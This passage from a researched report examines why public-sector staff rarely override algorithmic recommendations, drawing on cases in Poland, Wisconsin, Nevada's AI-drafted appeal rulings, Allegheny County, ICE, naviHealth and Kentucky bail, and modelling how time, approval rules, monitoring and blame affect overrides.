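Poland's profiling system ended for reasons that had little to do with overrides. The country's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool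 could use. That objection would have applied however much time counsellors had for interviews. The government then abolished profiling, with effect from December 2019.

### Child welfare work in Wisconsin

Polish counsellors met most people only briefly, but child welfare caseworkers, who may follow one family for years, can run out of time too. Over two years at a Wisconsin agency, Saxena and Guha observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. A case manager there had about 20 cases, which in a 40-hour week leaves two hours per case for home visits, safety assessments and driving children to appointments. The state's mandatory assessment, known as CANS, has 104 items, so at one minute per item it would take up most of a week's time for that case.

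Supervisors were also short of time. Each oversaw about 140 cases, which left 17 minutes per case per week if they did nothing else. Most case managers left within two years, so the people using the tool often had little experience with it.

In interviews, 80% of the participants said they had to use the foster care placement that CANS recommended. The tool has no data on how many foster homes are free. It sometimes recommended a residential centre with no places, so staff altered the scores to fit a home that would take the child. More time would not have solved this. An inspector who finds few overrides should ask whether staff had anywhere else to send the person, as well as whether they had time to question the recommendation.

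Staff also changed scores for better reasons. One consultant described a child who became severely ill around the holidays every year, when a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. CANS counts only behaviour from the past 30 days, so staff edited the scores in advance. They expected the illness because they knew the child, and a caseworker new to the case would probably have missed the pattern.

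The same agency used 7ei, a tool it developed itself, quite differently. The tool tracks seven aspects of a child's situation, such as relationships and the effects of trauma. Staff discuss these in dedicated meetings, where only the leader needs to know the scoring rules, so the others can concentrate on the family. Saxena and Guha argue that busy staff can come to treat any decision tool as a safe default, and that these meetings gave staff the time and space to avoid this.

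The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of time. 7ei shows how a case is changing and doesn't recommend a placement, so staff have less to override. The staff themselves reported the better results. A one-hour meeting of five people also takes five hours of staff time for a single case, more than twice what a case manager has for it in a week.

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* drew on eight months at an agency serving about 1,300 children. It concluded that algorithms should add to staff's judgement instead of replacing it, and can do so if the agency's procedures fully support them. The experience with 7ei fits this conclusion, but both studies took place in the same child welfare system, so their agreement is weaker support than if they came from different states.

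### What happens when experimenters shorten the time

Fieldwork can show that hurried staff rarely override recommendations, but hurried offices may also have worse managers or newer staff, which could explain the pattern. An experiment can isolate the effect of time by varying only how long staff have to decide.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 trained pathology experts in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. The experts estimated what share of the cells in an image were tumour cells, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but they abandoned an initially correct estimate because of wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though with so few participants the study could easily have missed a moderate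 effect. It did seem to make the errors worse, because the experts relied more heavily on the wrong advice.

Other studies give clearer evidence that time matters. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that people followed an AI's suggestion less closely when they had longer to decide. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024), people worked on logic puzzles with help from an AI. Time pressure changed which kinds of help worked best, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from those who didn't.

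Following advice more often under a deadline can be reasonable. If a hurried caseworker would be right 70% of the time and the algorithm 90%, accepting the recommendation is the better choice when the caseworker has noticed nothing odd. The harm comes in cases like Dana's, where the caseworker has information that would settle the matter but no time to use it.

None of these experiments tested a caseworker with a full day's caseload. They measure how a deadline affects judgement in a single decision, whereas Tom's ceiling would hold even if his judgement were perfect. An agency could study both in one planted-error test by giving staff 10 minutes per case in one half of the test and 20 in the other.

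### Nevada's drafted decisions

A language model can change how much time staff have to question a recommendation, because it can write the whole decision. In Nevada, people who disagree with a decision about their unemployment benefit can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) chose a Google system that reads the hearing transcript and documents, looks up the law and drafts the ruling. The referee then signs or changes the draft.

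In mid-2024, officials told The Nevada Independent that a written decision took three hours on average and that the AI could produce one within five minutes (*Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*). DETR's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, gave figures for the length of the referee's check in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). By March 2026, the check was expected to take much longer, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

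| Date | Writing by hand | AI draft | Referee's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 3 hours on average | Within 5 minutes | Not given |
| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

The reports of success came before the tool was in general use. In May 2025, Route Fifty described it as already working and making approvals four times faster. That September, Nevada DETR's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reported an equivalent time saving of "up to 75%". Six months later, DETR was still planning to introduce the tool "in the coming weeks", because poor accuracy in tests on old appeals had delayed the launch. The 75% figure is therefore more likely to describe tests than everyday work. The entry also applies it to both the time spent preparing a case and the time until a decision,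 which are different measures because a claimant can wait weeks for a ruling that takes an hour to write.

The tool also cannot account for much of the drop in the backlog. DETR's outstanding appeals fell from more than 40,000 in 2023 to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, but the state had approved the Google contract only the month before. No results from live use appear to be public yet.

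### Whether the savings depend on a short review

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents people in these appeals, told Gizmodo that the AI would save time only "if the review is very cursory". Nevada's own figures allow a rough check. The contract required the system to be right nine times out of ten, so the check assumes that one draft in ten is wrong, that the referee catches every wrong draft and that rewriting one takes as long as writing it by hand. It leaves out the time the AI spends drafting, since the referee can do other work meanwhile.

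| Type of appeal | Minutes by hand | Average with a 5-minute review | Average with a 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 15 | 6.5 | 31.5 |
| Average | 180 | 23 | 48 |
| Complex, taking a full day | 420 | 47 | 72 |

Shah's claim holds for simple appeals, where a half-hour review takes twice as long as writing the decision from scratch, but it is too strong for an average appeal. There, a 30-minute review still saves 73% of the time, close to what DETR advertised, and cutting the review to five minutes saves only 25 minutes more. Nevada could allow 30 minutes for review in most of the cases where the tool is useful.

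Thirty minutes may still be too short for the longest cases. Stanfield said a hearing can last up to five hours. At an ordinary speaking pace, that is roughly 45,000 words, which would take about three hours to read. A referee could read a sixth of it in half an hour, and about 3% in five minutes. Stanfield answers that referees took part in the hearing and know what they are looking for. This gives them an advantage over the Australian delegate who sees only the file, though that advantage will fade if the draft arrives two weeks later.

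The time needed for a check also depends on the kind of error. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to use all the documents. A referee can catch a wrong citation by looking it up, which takes a minute or two. But the draft doesn't show that a document was left out, so the referee has to remember it or go back through the file. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said that the department had fixed both problems, but a five-minute review would be poor protection if the tool started leaving out documents again.

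Stanfield also expects referees to do less legal research and sees the system as a training tool, because it can find laws that a referee has never come across. A referee who does not know a law would struggle to notice that it is the wrong one. Checking it properly would mean doing some of the research the tool was meant to save.

The greater danger is that managers will allow time for reviewing drafts but not for rewriting them. If each review takes 30 minutes, a referee could sign 14 decisions in a 420-minute day. But if one draft in ten is wrong, the referee will have to rewrite an average of 1.4 a day. At three hours each, that would take 252 minutes, or 60% of the day. A realistic target would be eight or nine decisions. A target of 14 leaves the referee no time to rewrite any drafts, just as a caseworker with 42 cases has no time to override any recommendations. Bryan Driscoll, a human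 resources consultant, makes a similar point in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, writing that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes the bottleneck and knows it.

Having a model draft decisions also weakens one remedy for one-sided paperwork, which is to require written reasons whether staff accept or reject a recommendation. A referee who accepts the draft already has the model's reasons, while one who disagrees has to write new ones. Under the plan that Gizmodo described in 2024, DETR would also investigate each disagreement between referee and draft. This could help it repair the tool, but a referee might reasonably wonder whether DETR was investigating the tool or the referee.

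A missed error can be hard to undo. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't substitute its own judgement for a referee's on questions of fact. If the model invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, the court may be unable to correct the error.

DETR could answer many of these doubts by publishing how long referees spend on each draft and how often they change the outcome, with simple and complex appeals shown separately. If the median review of a five-hour hearing took four minutes, it would be clear without an experiment that something was wrong.

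## Supervisor approval, monitoring and performance targets

Nevada's plan to investigate every disagreement between a referee and a draft could deter referees from disagreeing even if they had plenty of time to check. Agencies also control overrides by requiring a manager's approval, counting them, or setting targets that reward agreement with the algorithm. These controls can deter staff who have the power and the time to override. An inspector who measures only how long the override form takes will miss most of this effect.

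### Asking a manager

Tom's manager has to agree before he can keep paying Dana. The conversation takes time, and if the manager refuses, Tom has spent his time for nothing. With approval added, the model of his choice becomes

p × a × v > t + d + r

where a is the chance that the manager approves an override that is right. The conversation counts towards d. Suppose again that Tom values a correction at 60 minutes, the check takes 12 and the form takes 10, and that talking to the manager takes another 8:

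| Manager's habit | Tom asks for an override if he is |
|---|---|
| No approval needed | more than 37% sure |
| Approves every correct override | more than 50% sure |
| Refuses one correct override in five | more than 63% sure |
| Refuses one in three | more than 75% sure |
| Refuses half | never |

In the last row, the manager's log would contain no refused requests from Tom, because he has stopped asking. An inspector who sees a 100% approval rate therefore can't tell whether the manager is easy-going or so strict that staff bring only the most obvious cases. The number of requests helps to distinguish these possibilities. If two managers each approve 95% of requests, but one team makes 40 a month and a similar team makes two, the inspector has good reason to visit the second team.

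Managers can also run out of time to approve overrides. Suppose Tom's manager supervises eight caseworkers, who each handle 40 cases a day. If the manager has an hour a day for approvals and each approval takes 12 minutes, the team can override the algorithm in at most five of its 320 daily cases, or 1.6%. Giving the caseworkers more time would not raise this limit.

The approval log should show when each request arrived, when and how the manager answered, and the reason for the answer. It should also include requests that staff withdrew. The inspector needs to know what happens to the case while a request waits. If the agency suspends Dana's payment during that time, a three-week delay hurts her almost as much as a refusal. Experienced staff can then read a sample of approved and refused requests without seeing the manager's answer. If they would have approved most of the refused ones, the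 manager is blocking good overrides.

Many override requests are refused in conversation and never logged. Caseworkers can usually remember the last time somebody talked them out of an override, so asking them can help uncover these cases.

### The Allegheny score and its approval rule

The most closely studied approval rule is the one for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. When somebody reports possible neglect, a call screener speaks to the caller, searches the county's records and runs the tool. The original version had two models. One predicted whether a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. Each model scored every child in the report from 1 to 20, and the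 screener saw only the highest score.

The call screener recommends whether to "screen in" the report (send it for investigation), and a supervisor makes the final decision. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the report as a "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still screen it out, but had to follow an override procedure and write down the reasons. State law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those alleging abuse, whatever the score.

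The rule applies in one direction only. The county has since added a recommendation to screen out reports with low scores and no young children, but staff can override it without a supervisor's special approval. This makes it harder to leave a high-scoring child without an investigation than to investigate a low-scoring family needlessly, which is a defensible choice for a child protection agency. An inspector who finds a similar rule elsewhere should ask whether anyone chose its direction deliberately.

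The tool remains in use. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the third version, from July 2019, as the latest. Reports now get the high-risk flag if the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. The screener then sees a warning instead of a number.

### What staff did with wrong scores

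For about the first year and a half, a software fault gave call screeners many wrong scores. Database queries returned zeros for families that did have a history, so the tool often rated families as safer than it would have with correct data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova tested whether staff noticed by comparing the displayed score with the score the model should have produced, in reports from August 2016 to December 2017.

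Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions also seem to have been well founded, since more than half of the investigated families in the first group later received services, compared with 15% of those in the second. The researchers think it helped that staff could still open the county's records, which contained the right information, and that many had learned the job before the tool existed.

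There is much less evidence on wrong flags. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those that should not have been flagged. They were somewhat more likely to override wrong flags, but still followed more than half of them. A 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* counted only 41 wrongly flagged reports, so the data are consistent with a true investigation rate anywhere between about 42% and 72%.

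In the 2022 version, the researchers also compared these reports with similar ones that had no flag, taking account of the allegations, the month and the call screener. Staff were more likely to investigate the wrongly flagged reports, and investigators seemed less likely to find that those families needed services, but neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. They describe a "slight tendency" towards automation bias where screening out needed approval. The burden of overriding could equally explain this, since a supervisor who knows that a flag is wrong may still not want to write the explanation.

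Missing flags were far more common. By the model's correct scores, 2,849 reports should have had a flag, but the fault hid it in 1,958 of them, or 69%. Staff investigated these at about the same rate as the reports whose flag did appear. If the approval rule had been the main reason staff investigated dangerous cases, the rate should have dropped where the rule didn't apply. This is a reason to doubt that the rule had much effect in its first 17 months, although the two groups may have differed in other ways because the fault didn't affect reports at random.

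### Four override rates for one rule

Depending on how researchers count, staff overrode between 21% and 34% of the mandatory flags.

| What the researchers counted | Share screened out |
|---|---|
| Reports whose flag staff saw (2020 study) | 34% |
| Reports that should have had a flag (2020 study) | 29% |
| Reports that should have had a flag (2022 version) | 23% |
| Children with a flag, using corrected scores (Cheng and colleagues) | 21% |

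The last figure comes from *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). Only the 34% is strictly an override rate.

All four figures are far above the 5% for Spain's VioGén, the 1% for RisCanvi and the 0.58% for Poland's jobseeker profiles. Overrides can therefore be common even when they need approval. The way Allegheny organises the work may explain this. Its supervisors already read every report and make every decision, so a call screener doesn't have to interrupt a manager to ask for a favour. The extra work is mostly the written explanation, and it falls to the supervisor, who has more authority than Tom and probably less to fear.

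### Monthly counts and an unspoken limit

In July 2021, five years after the tool's launch, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the office to watch staff at work and interview nine call screeners and four supervisors (*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, 2022). Staff described monthly meetings in which an internal analytics team discussed how often they had overridden the mandatory flags. They knew of no official limit, but felt that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken one.

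Some call screeners and supervisors said they sometimes followed the tool against their own judgement. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". They thought the recommendation was wrong, so this wasn't automation bias. Staff also found the written explanations tedious. The tool's designers had intended the writing to make people slow down and reflect, and had hoped to collect useful feedback from it. But when staff did get a reply, it was often an explanation of why the score had been right, and some stopped commenting.

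Following the tool against their own judgement caused staff trouble with colleagues. Investigators, who never see the score, complained to supervisors about being sent to families with no obvious problem. One supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13 partly to spare the investigators. A call screener estimated that the county would need at least 50% more investigators if staff always followed the tool.

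Thirteen people in one office can't show how common this was. The study also doesn't establish that the analytics team wanted fewer overrides, since the team may have been looking for faults in the tool. But people can feel pressure that nobody meant to apply, particularly if a count appears on a screen every month without any explanation of its purpose.

Monthly counts also vary by chance. A supervisor who sees 50 flagged reports a month and overrides 34% of them will average 17 overrides, but can have 10 one month and 24 the next. If managers question anyone with more than 20, they will question this supervisor in roughly one month out of seven, even if the supervisor's approach hasn't changed. Someone who doesn't know where the limit is will probably stay well below it to be safe.

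These interviews seem to contradict the glitch study, in which staff overrode a third of the flags. Timing may explain the difference, since the wrong scores date from 2016 and 2017, and by 2021 staff believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. The county could check whether they were right by using its own records to calculate a monthly override rate from 2016 to the present.

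Pressure not to override the tool openly can also encourage staff to do so covertly, through the data they enter. The county told staff little about how the model worked, to stop them gaming it, so some experimented by running the tool without a family member, adding the person back and comparing the scores. One staff member described holding back when entering allegations that might raise the score unfairly. That could be sensible caution about exaggerating a report or a way to avoid a flag that would need an explanation.

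To judge a monitoring system, an inspector should ask for the monitoring reports, the slides and minutes of any meeting about them, and a list of who receives them. The inspector should check whether the reports name individuals and whether anybody also counts the wrong recommendations that staff accepted. Staff who hear about their overrides every month but never about their acceptances will conclude that accepting is safer. The inspector can also ask staff and managers separately how many overrides would be too many. If managers say there is no limit and staff say "about 20", the agency has a limit it didn't intend. Australia's aged care department could also create an unintended limit by raising unusual overrides with the organisations it pays.

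### Racial gaps with and without the staff

The much-quoted finding that Allegheny's staff cut the tool's racial gap from 20 points to 9 also comes from Cheng and colleagues. The county later sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the whole analysis. Their corrected figures for the share of children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated, are these:

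| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The first row is a hypothetical in which the county investigates every child with a score of 15 or more. The county has never done this, and it would have meant more investigations in total. But the 2022 version of the glitch study held the number of investigations constant and found a similar pattern, with a gap of 15 points for the tool alone and 9 points with staff.

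The re-analysis also reversed a result about accuracy. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the staff in the original data, but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data, so Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which is more accurate. Their measure was doubtful anyway, because it relies on what later happened to the child, which depends partly on whether the county investigated.

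Staff may have narrowed the racial gap by discounting family history that no longer mattered. Call screeners told Kawakami and colleagues about a father whose history seemed to have raised the family's score, although he was in jail and had no contact with the child. The researchers also watched a call screener disregard a parent's criminal record because it was more than ten years old. The tool counts all such records, so families with a long history of contact with the authorities benefit most when staff consider whether that history is still relevant. According to the 2022 glitch study, staff followed the score no more readily for one racial group than for another, and the gap shrank because they also used other information.

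Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared staff with and without the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with scores of 18 or more, where most of the flags are, the gap fell by 6 points, or 65%. The differences between individual call screeners also shrank.

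The researchers attribute an important part of this improvement to the approval rule. They may be right about the later years, but the score, the flag and the rule were introduced together, and the fault hid more than two-thirds of the flags until the end of 2017, so the rule can hardly explain the early improvement. Two of the three authors also helped to build the tool. The 2022 glitch study, which covered a shorter period, found no clear change in the racial gap after the tool's launch.

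The racial gap can also shrink because staff investigate more reports. In the 2020 study, staff investigated more of the highest-risk reports after the launch, and the rise was slightly sharper for white children. That is an improvement only if those children needed help. Rittenhouse and colleagues offer some encouraging evidence. The share of reports that staff screened out and that ended with a child's removal within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. *Better Together?* (2025), a child protection field experiment, also found a smaller racial gap, though among low-risk children.

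The studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. The tool probably made call screeners more consistent with each other, and staff corrected some of its errors. An approval rule strict enough to stop overrides would probably have kept the consistency but prevented the corrections. In its early years, Allegheny's rule left staff plenty of room to override the tool, though by 2021 some felt they had less.

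### When a second opinion is worth its cost

Managers have good reasons to want to review overrides. A second person may remember a rule that the caseworker forgot, or notice that the caseworker is doing a friend a favour. But some staff stop requesting overrides when they need approval, and whether the review is still worthwhile depends mainly on how often their overrides are wrong.

Suppose staff would make 400 overrides a year without an approval rule. With the rule, the manager refuses three in four of the wrong overrides and one in ten of the right ones. The table compares an office where 40% of overrides are wrong with one where 10% are.

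| | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% wrong, no approval | 240 | 160 | 80 |
| 40% wrong, approval | 216 | 40 | 176 |
| 40% wrong, approval, staff drop half their requests | 108 | 20 | 88 |
| 10% wrong, no approval | 360 | 40 | 320 |
| 10% wrong, approval | 324 | 10 | 314 |
| 10% wrong, approval, staff drop half their requests | 162 | 5 | 157 |

Requiring approval is worthwhile in the first office, even if it deters half the requests. In the second office, it does slight harm at best and a lot of harm if staff stop asking. An agency can find out which office it resembles by having independent reviewers read a sample of past overrides. However, the example treats every mistake as equally serious. If a wrong override could leave a child in danger, an agency might reasonably want a second opinion even when nine out of ten overrides are right.

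The case for counting overrides is stronger, because some problems are visible only when totals are compared across cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Each judge may still have had a plausible reason in each case.

The same paper also cites research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions, so monitoring does not always make people follow a machine. The Allegheny meetings may have had a different effect because of what staff had to answer for. If a manager asks Tom to justify a handful of his decisions every month, including some acceptances, he has a reason to open the bank statements, but being asked only about his overrides gives him a reason to override less often.

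### Override ceilings for young people and a tool that stopped recommending release

Some agencies set an explicit limit on overrides, so staff don't have to guess how many are acceptable. In the United States, many counties use a points-based form to decide whether to detain an arrested young person or send them home until the court hearing. The Annie E. Casey Foundation, a charity that helps counties reduce youth detention, advises them to keep discretionary overrides to roughly 15% to 20% or less. It is mainly concerned about staff detaining young people whose scores indicate they can go home.

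This kind of ceiling protects the person whose case is being decided, because it limits how often staff can choose the harsher option. A similar ceiling in Tom's agency, however, would limit his power to keep paying Dana. An inspector who finds a ceiling should therefore check whether it limits harsher or more lenient overrides and, as with any override rate, what total the percentage is calculated from.

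A strict ceiling can also prevent justified overrides once staff reach it. Suppose 200 young people in a county score low enough for release in a year. With a strict limit of 15%, the county could detain 30 of them. If it reached 30 in October, staff would have to release a young person in November even if they had just learned of a serious threat to a relative. A ceiling works better if reaching it prompts a review of the files. If the overrides were sound, the county should correct the form.

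An agency can affect overrides without changing its rule on supervisor approval, as US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did. From 2013 it used a nationwide tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, to rate whether an arrested immigrant was likely to endanger the public or miss a hearing. The tool could recommend detention or release, and officers and their supervisors could disagree with it. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the release recommendation in 2017. After that change, officers could no longer release someone by agreeing with the tool.

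According to a lawsuit by the New York Civil Liberties Union, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people whom the tool rated low risk from 2013 to June 2017, and about 3% after that. The government had also hardened its detention policy, so the change in the software does not explain the whole drop. A count of overrides would be misleading here, because an officer who detained a low-risk person might have been overriding the tool before the change but was agreeing with it afterwards. An inspector should ask for every version of the list of possible recommendations, with dates.

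### naviHealth and the alleged 1% target

A target for agreeing with the algorithm is the most direct of these controls, because it can affect a worker's pay or job. The best-known allegation of such a target concerns naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. naviHealth managed nursing home and rehabilitation stays for patients in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under the US public health programme for older and disabled people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how many days of care a patient would need.

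In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported, citing internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, later tightened to 1%. A class action filed that month alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the predictions. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to decide coverage. It says the tool was a guide for families and care providers, and that doctors made coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

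In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence. The judge did not decide whether the target existed or whether it cut anyone's care short.

If staff did have such a target, it left them very little room. For a care manager with 25 patients, each predicted to stay 16 days, the total would be 400 days. A 3% margin would allow 12 extra days across all the patients, and a 1% margin would allow four. If one patient got an infection and needed another week, the care manager would miss the 1% target unless other patients went home early. The company's reply, even if true, doesn't fully resolve this concern. A doctor may sign the final decision, but a care manager with a target still has a reason to recommend the predicted date and leave out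 details that would support a longer stay.

Targets rarely appear in the algorithm's manual. An inspector should ask for the appraisal criteria, the bonus rules and a few completed appraisals with the names removed, and look for words such as "variance", "adherence" and "compliance". If a contractor makes the decisions, its contract may contain the same terms, and a penalty for exceeding the predicted spending would work much like a target for agreeing with the algorithm. These documents could confirm claims such as the Home Office's statement that it has no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations.

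Decision records can provide a further check. If managers introduced a target in January, the inspector can compare the gap between predicted and actual stays in the months before and after. A better algorithm would also narrow the gap, so the inspector should check whether the algorithm changed at the same time. If it did not, and far more patients began going home on exactly the predicted day, staff had probably started timing discharges to match the prediction.

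## Who is blamed when a decision turns out badly

Even without a target for agreeing with the algorithm, staff may accept recommendations they doubt because they expect more trouble from a wrong override than from a wrong acceptance. This expected trouble is the personal risk, r, in the model of Tom's choice. An inspector can measure how long a form takes, but has to estimate r by finding out who is blamed when a decision turns out badly.

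### The four outcomes

When the algorithm recommends suspending Dana's benefit, Tom's decision can end in four ways:

| Tom's decision | Effect on Dana | Who probably gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly accepts | Loses money she wasn't owed | Nobody |
| Wrongly accepts | Loses her rent money | Often nobody; otherwise the agency, the algorithm or Tom |
| Rightly overrides | Keeps her rent money | Nobody, though Tom rarely gets any credit |
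| Wrongly overrides | Gets money she may have to repay | Tom |

If Tom wrongly keeps paying Dana, an auditor who finds the mistake will also find his name and his paragraph of reasons in the file. If he wrongly accepts the suspension, nobody looks into it unless Dana appeals and wins, and Tom can then say that he followed the recommendation.

Staff face less risk of blame when they override a lenient recommendation. If a tool recommends releasing a defendant and the judge orders jail instead, nobody can prove the override wrong, because nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved if released. Fear of blame therefore mostly deters lenient overrides, and it may encourage harsh ones.

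Suppose Tom would lose the equivalent of 120 minutes to awkward meetings and worry after a wrong override, but 10 after a wrong acceptance. He is 80% sure that the suspension is wrong. He would therefore lose an average of 24 minutes by overriding (20% of 120) and 8 by accepting (80% of 10). Accepting reduces his average loss by two-thirds, although it has an 80% chance of stopping money that Dana is owed.

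The difference between the two averages, 16 minutes, is the r in the model. It shrinks as Tom becomes surer. If a correction is still worth 60 minutes to him, checking takes 12 and the form takes 10, his threshold depends on the blame like this:

| Cost to Tom of a wrong override | Cost to Tom of a wrong acceptance | Tom overrides if he is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | more than 37% sure |
| 120 | 10 | more than 75% sure |
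| 120 | 120 | more than 47% sure |
| 10 | 10 | more than 40% sure |

Tom's willingness to override depends much more on the difference between the penalties for wrong overrides and wrong acceptances than on how severe those penalties are. An agency could close the gap by punishing wrong acceptances more heavily, but Tom might then avoid deciding at all and leave Dana's case on hold while he asks for more documents. Treating honest wrong overrides more leniently looks safer.

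### Kentucky's bail recommendations

If blame matters this much, a recommendation could change decisions even when it contains no new information. Albright (2025) tested this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, using about 131,000 bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013.

Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a court officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The officer had scored the defendant on 12 yes-or-no questions, which McKay (2025) lists in *Who decides?* For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges could hear the risk level but not the number of points.

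A new law, House Bill 463, took effect on 8 June 2011. It recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up 90% of cases, and made no recommendation for the rest. The risk scoring stayed the same. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough.

Before the law, judges set no money bail in about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. After it took effect, that share rose by 15 percentage points, or roughly half, relative to the trend in high-risk cases. Albright excluded offences for which the law also directed police to issue a citation instead of arresting people, because this could have changed the mix of defendants.

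To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. After June 2011, defendants with 13 points got the recommendation and those with 14 did not, although their predicted risks were almost the same. The two groups also differed in the label the judge heard and, often, in whether they had a felony record, but those differences existed before the law too. Defendants just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail before June 2011 and 12.7 percentage points more likely afterwards, so adding the recommendation accounts for the extra 6.2 percentage points. Judges set no money bail for only 16% of defendants with 14 points, so this is an increase of nearly 40%.

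The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to a level they hadn't heard before. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. The ratio suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation's own effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%. These estimates are fairly rough because the data cover less than three months before the law.

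The effect also appeared in cases where the score could have given judges almost no new information. Among people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors, the share without money bail rose from 66% to about 81%.

Albright argues that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge. People can see that a release was a mistake if the defendant commits a crime, but they can't see that a defendant kept in jail would have been harmless. McKay describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail in 2018 because he couldn't pay $7,500, and no record could show whether he would have come back to court. After the 2011 law, a judge whose decision to release someone went wrong could point out that the legislature had recommended it.

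The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because the recommendation changed their idea of a normal decision. Nobody measured how much criticism the judges expected. Albright is more cautious in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website than in the 2025 paper, referring to "changing the cost of certain decisions" and not mentioning liability.

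Judges also kept overriding the recommendations. If the share of defendants without money bail rose from 31% to about 46%, judges rejected the recommendation in more than half of the cases that had one. They needed only a few words to override it, and setting money bail rarely gets a judge into trouble. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that judges differed widely in how closely they followed the recommendations, and that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. This is compatible with Albright's result, because some defendants can pay money bail, so a change in the first bail decision doesn't always change who ends up in jail.

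### Elections and public opinion

If judges fear public blame, they should follow harsh recommendations more often when voters are paying attention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that, just before competitive partisan elections, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. They went back to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct before trial barely changed, so the extra caution seems to have achieved little.

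Judges have some reason to worry. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Part of the criticism was that the bail didn't match the risk assessment.

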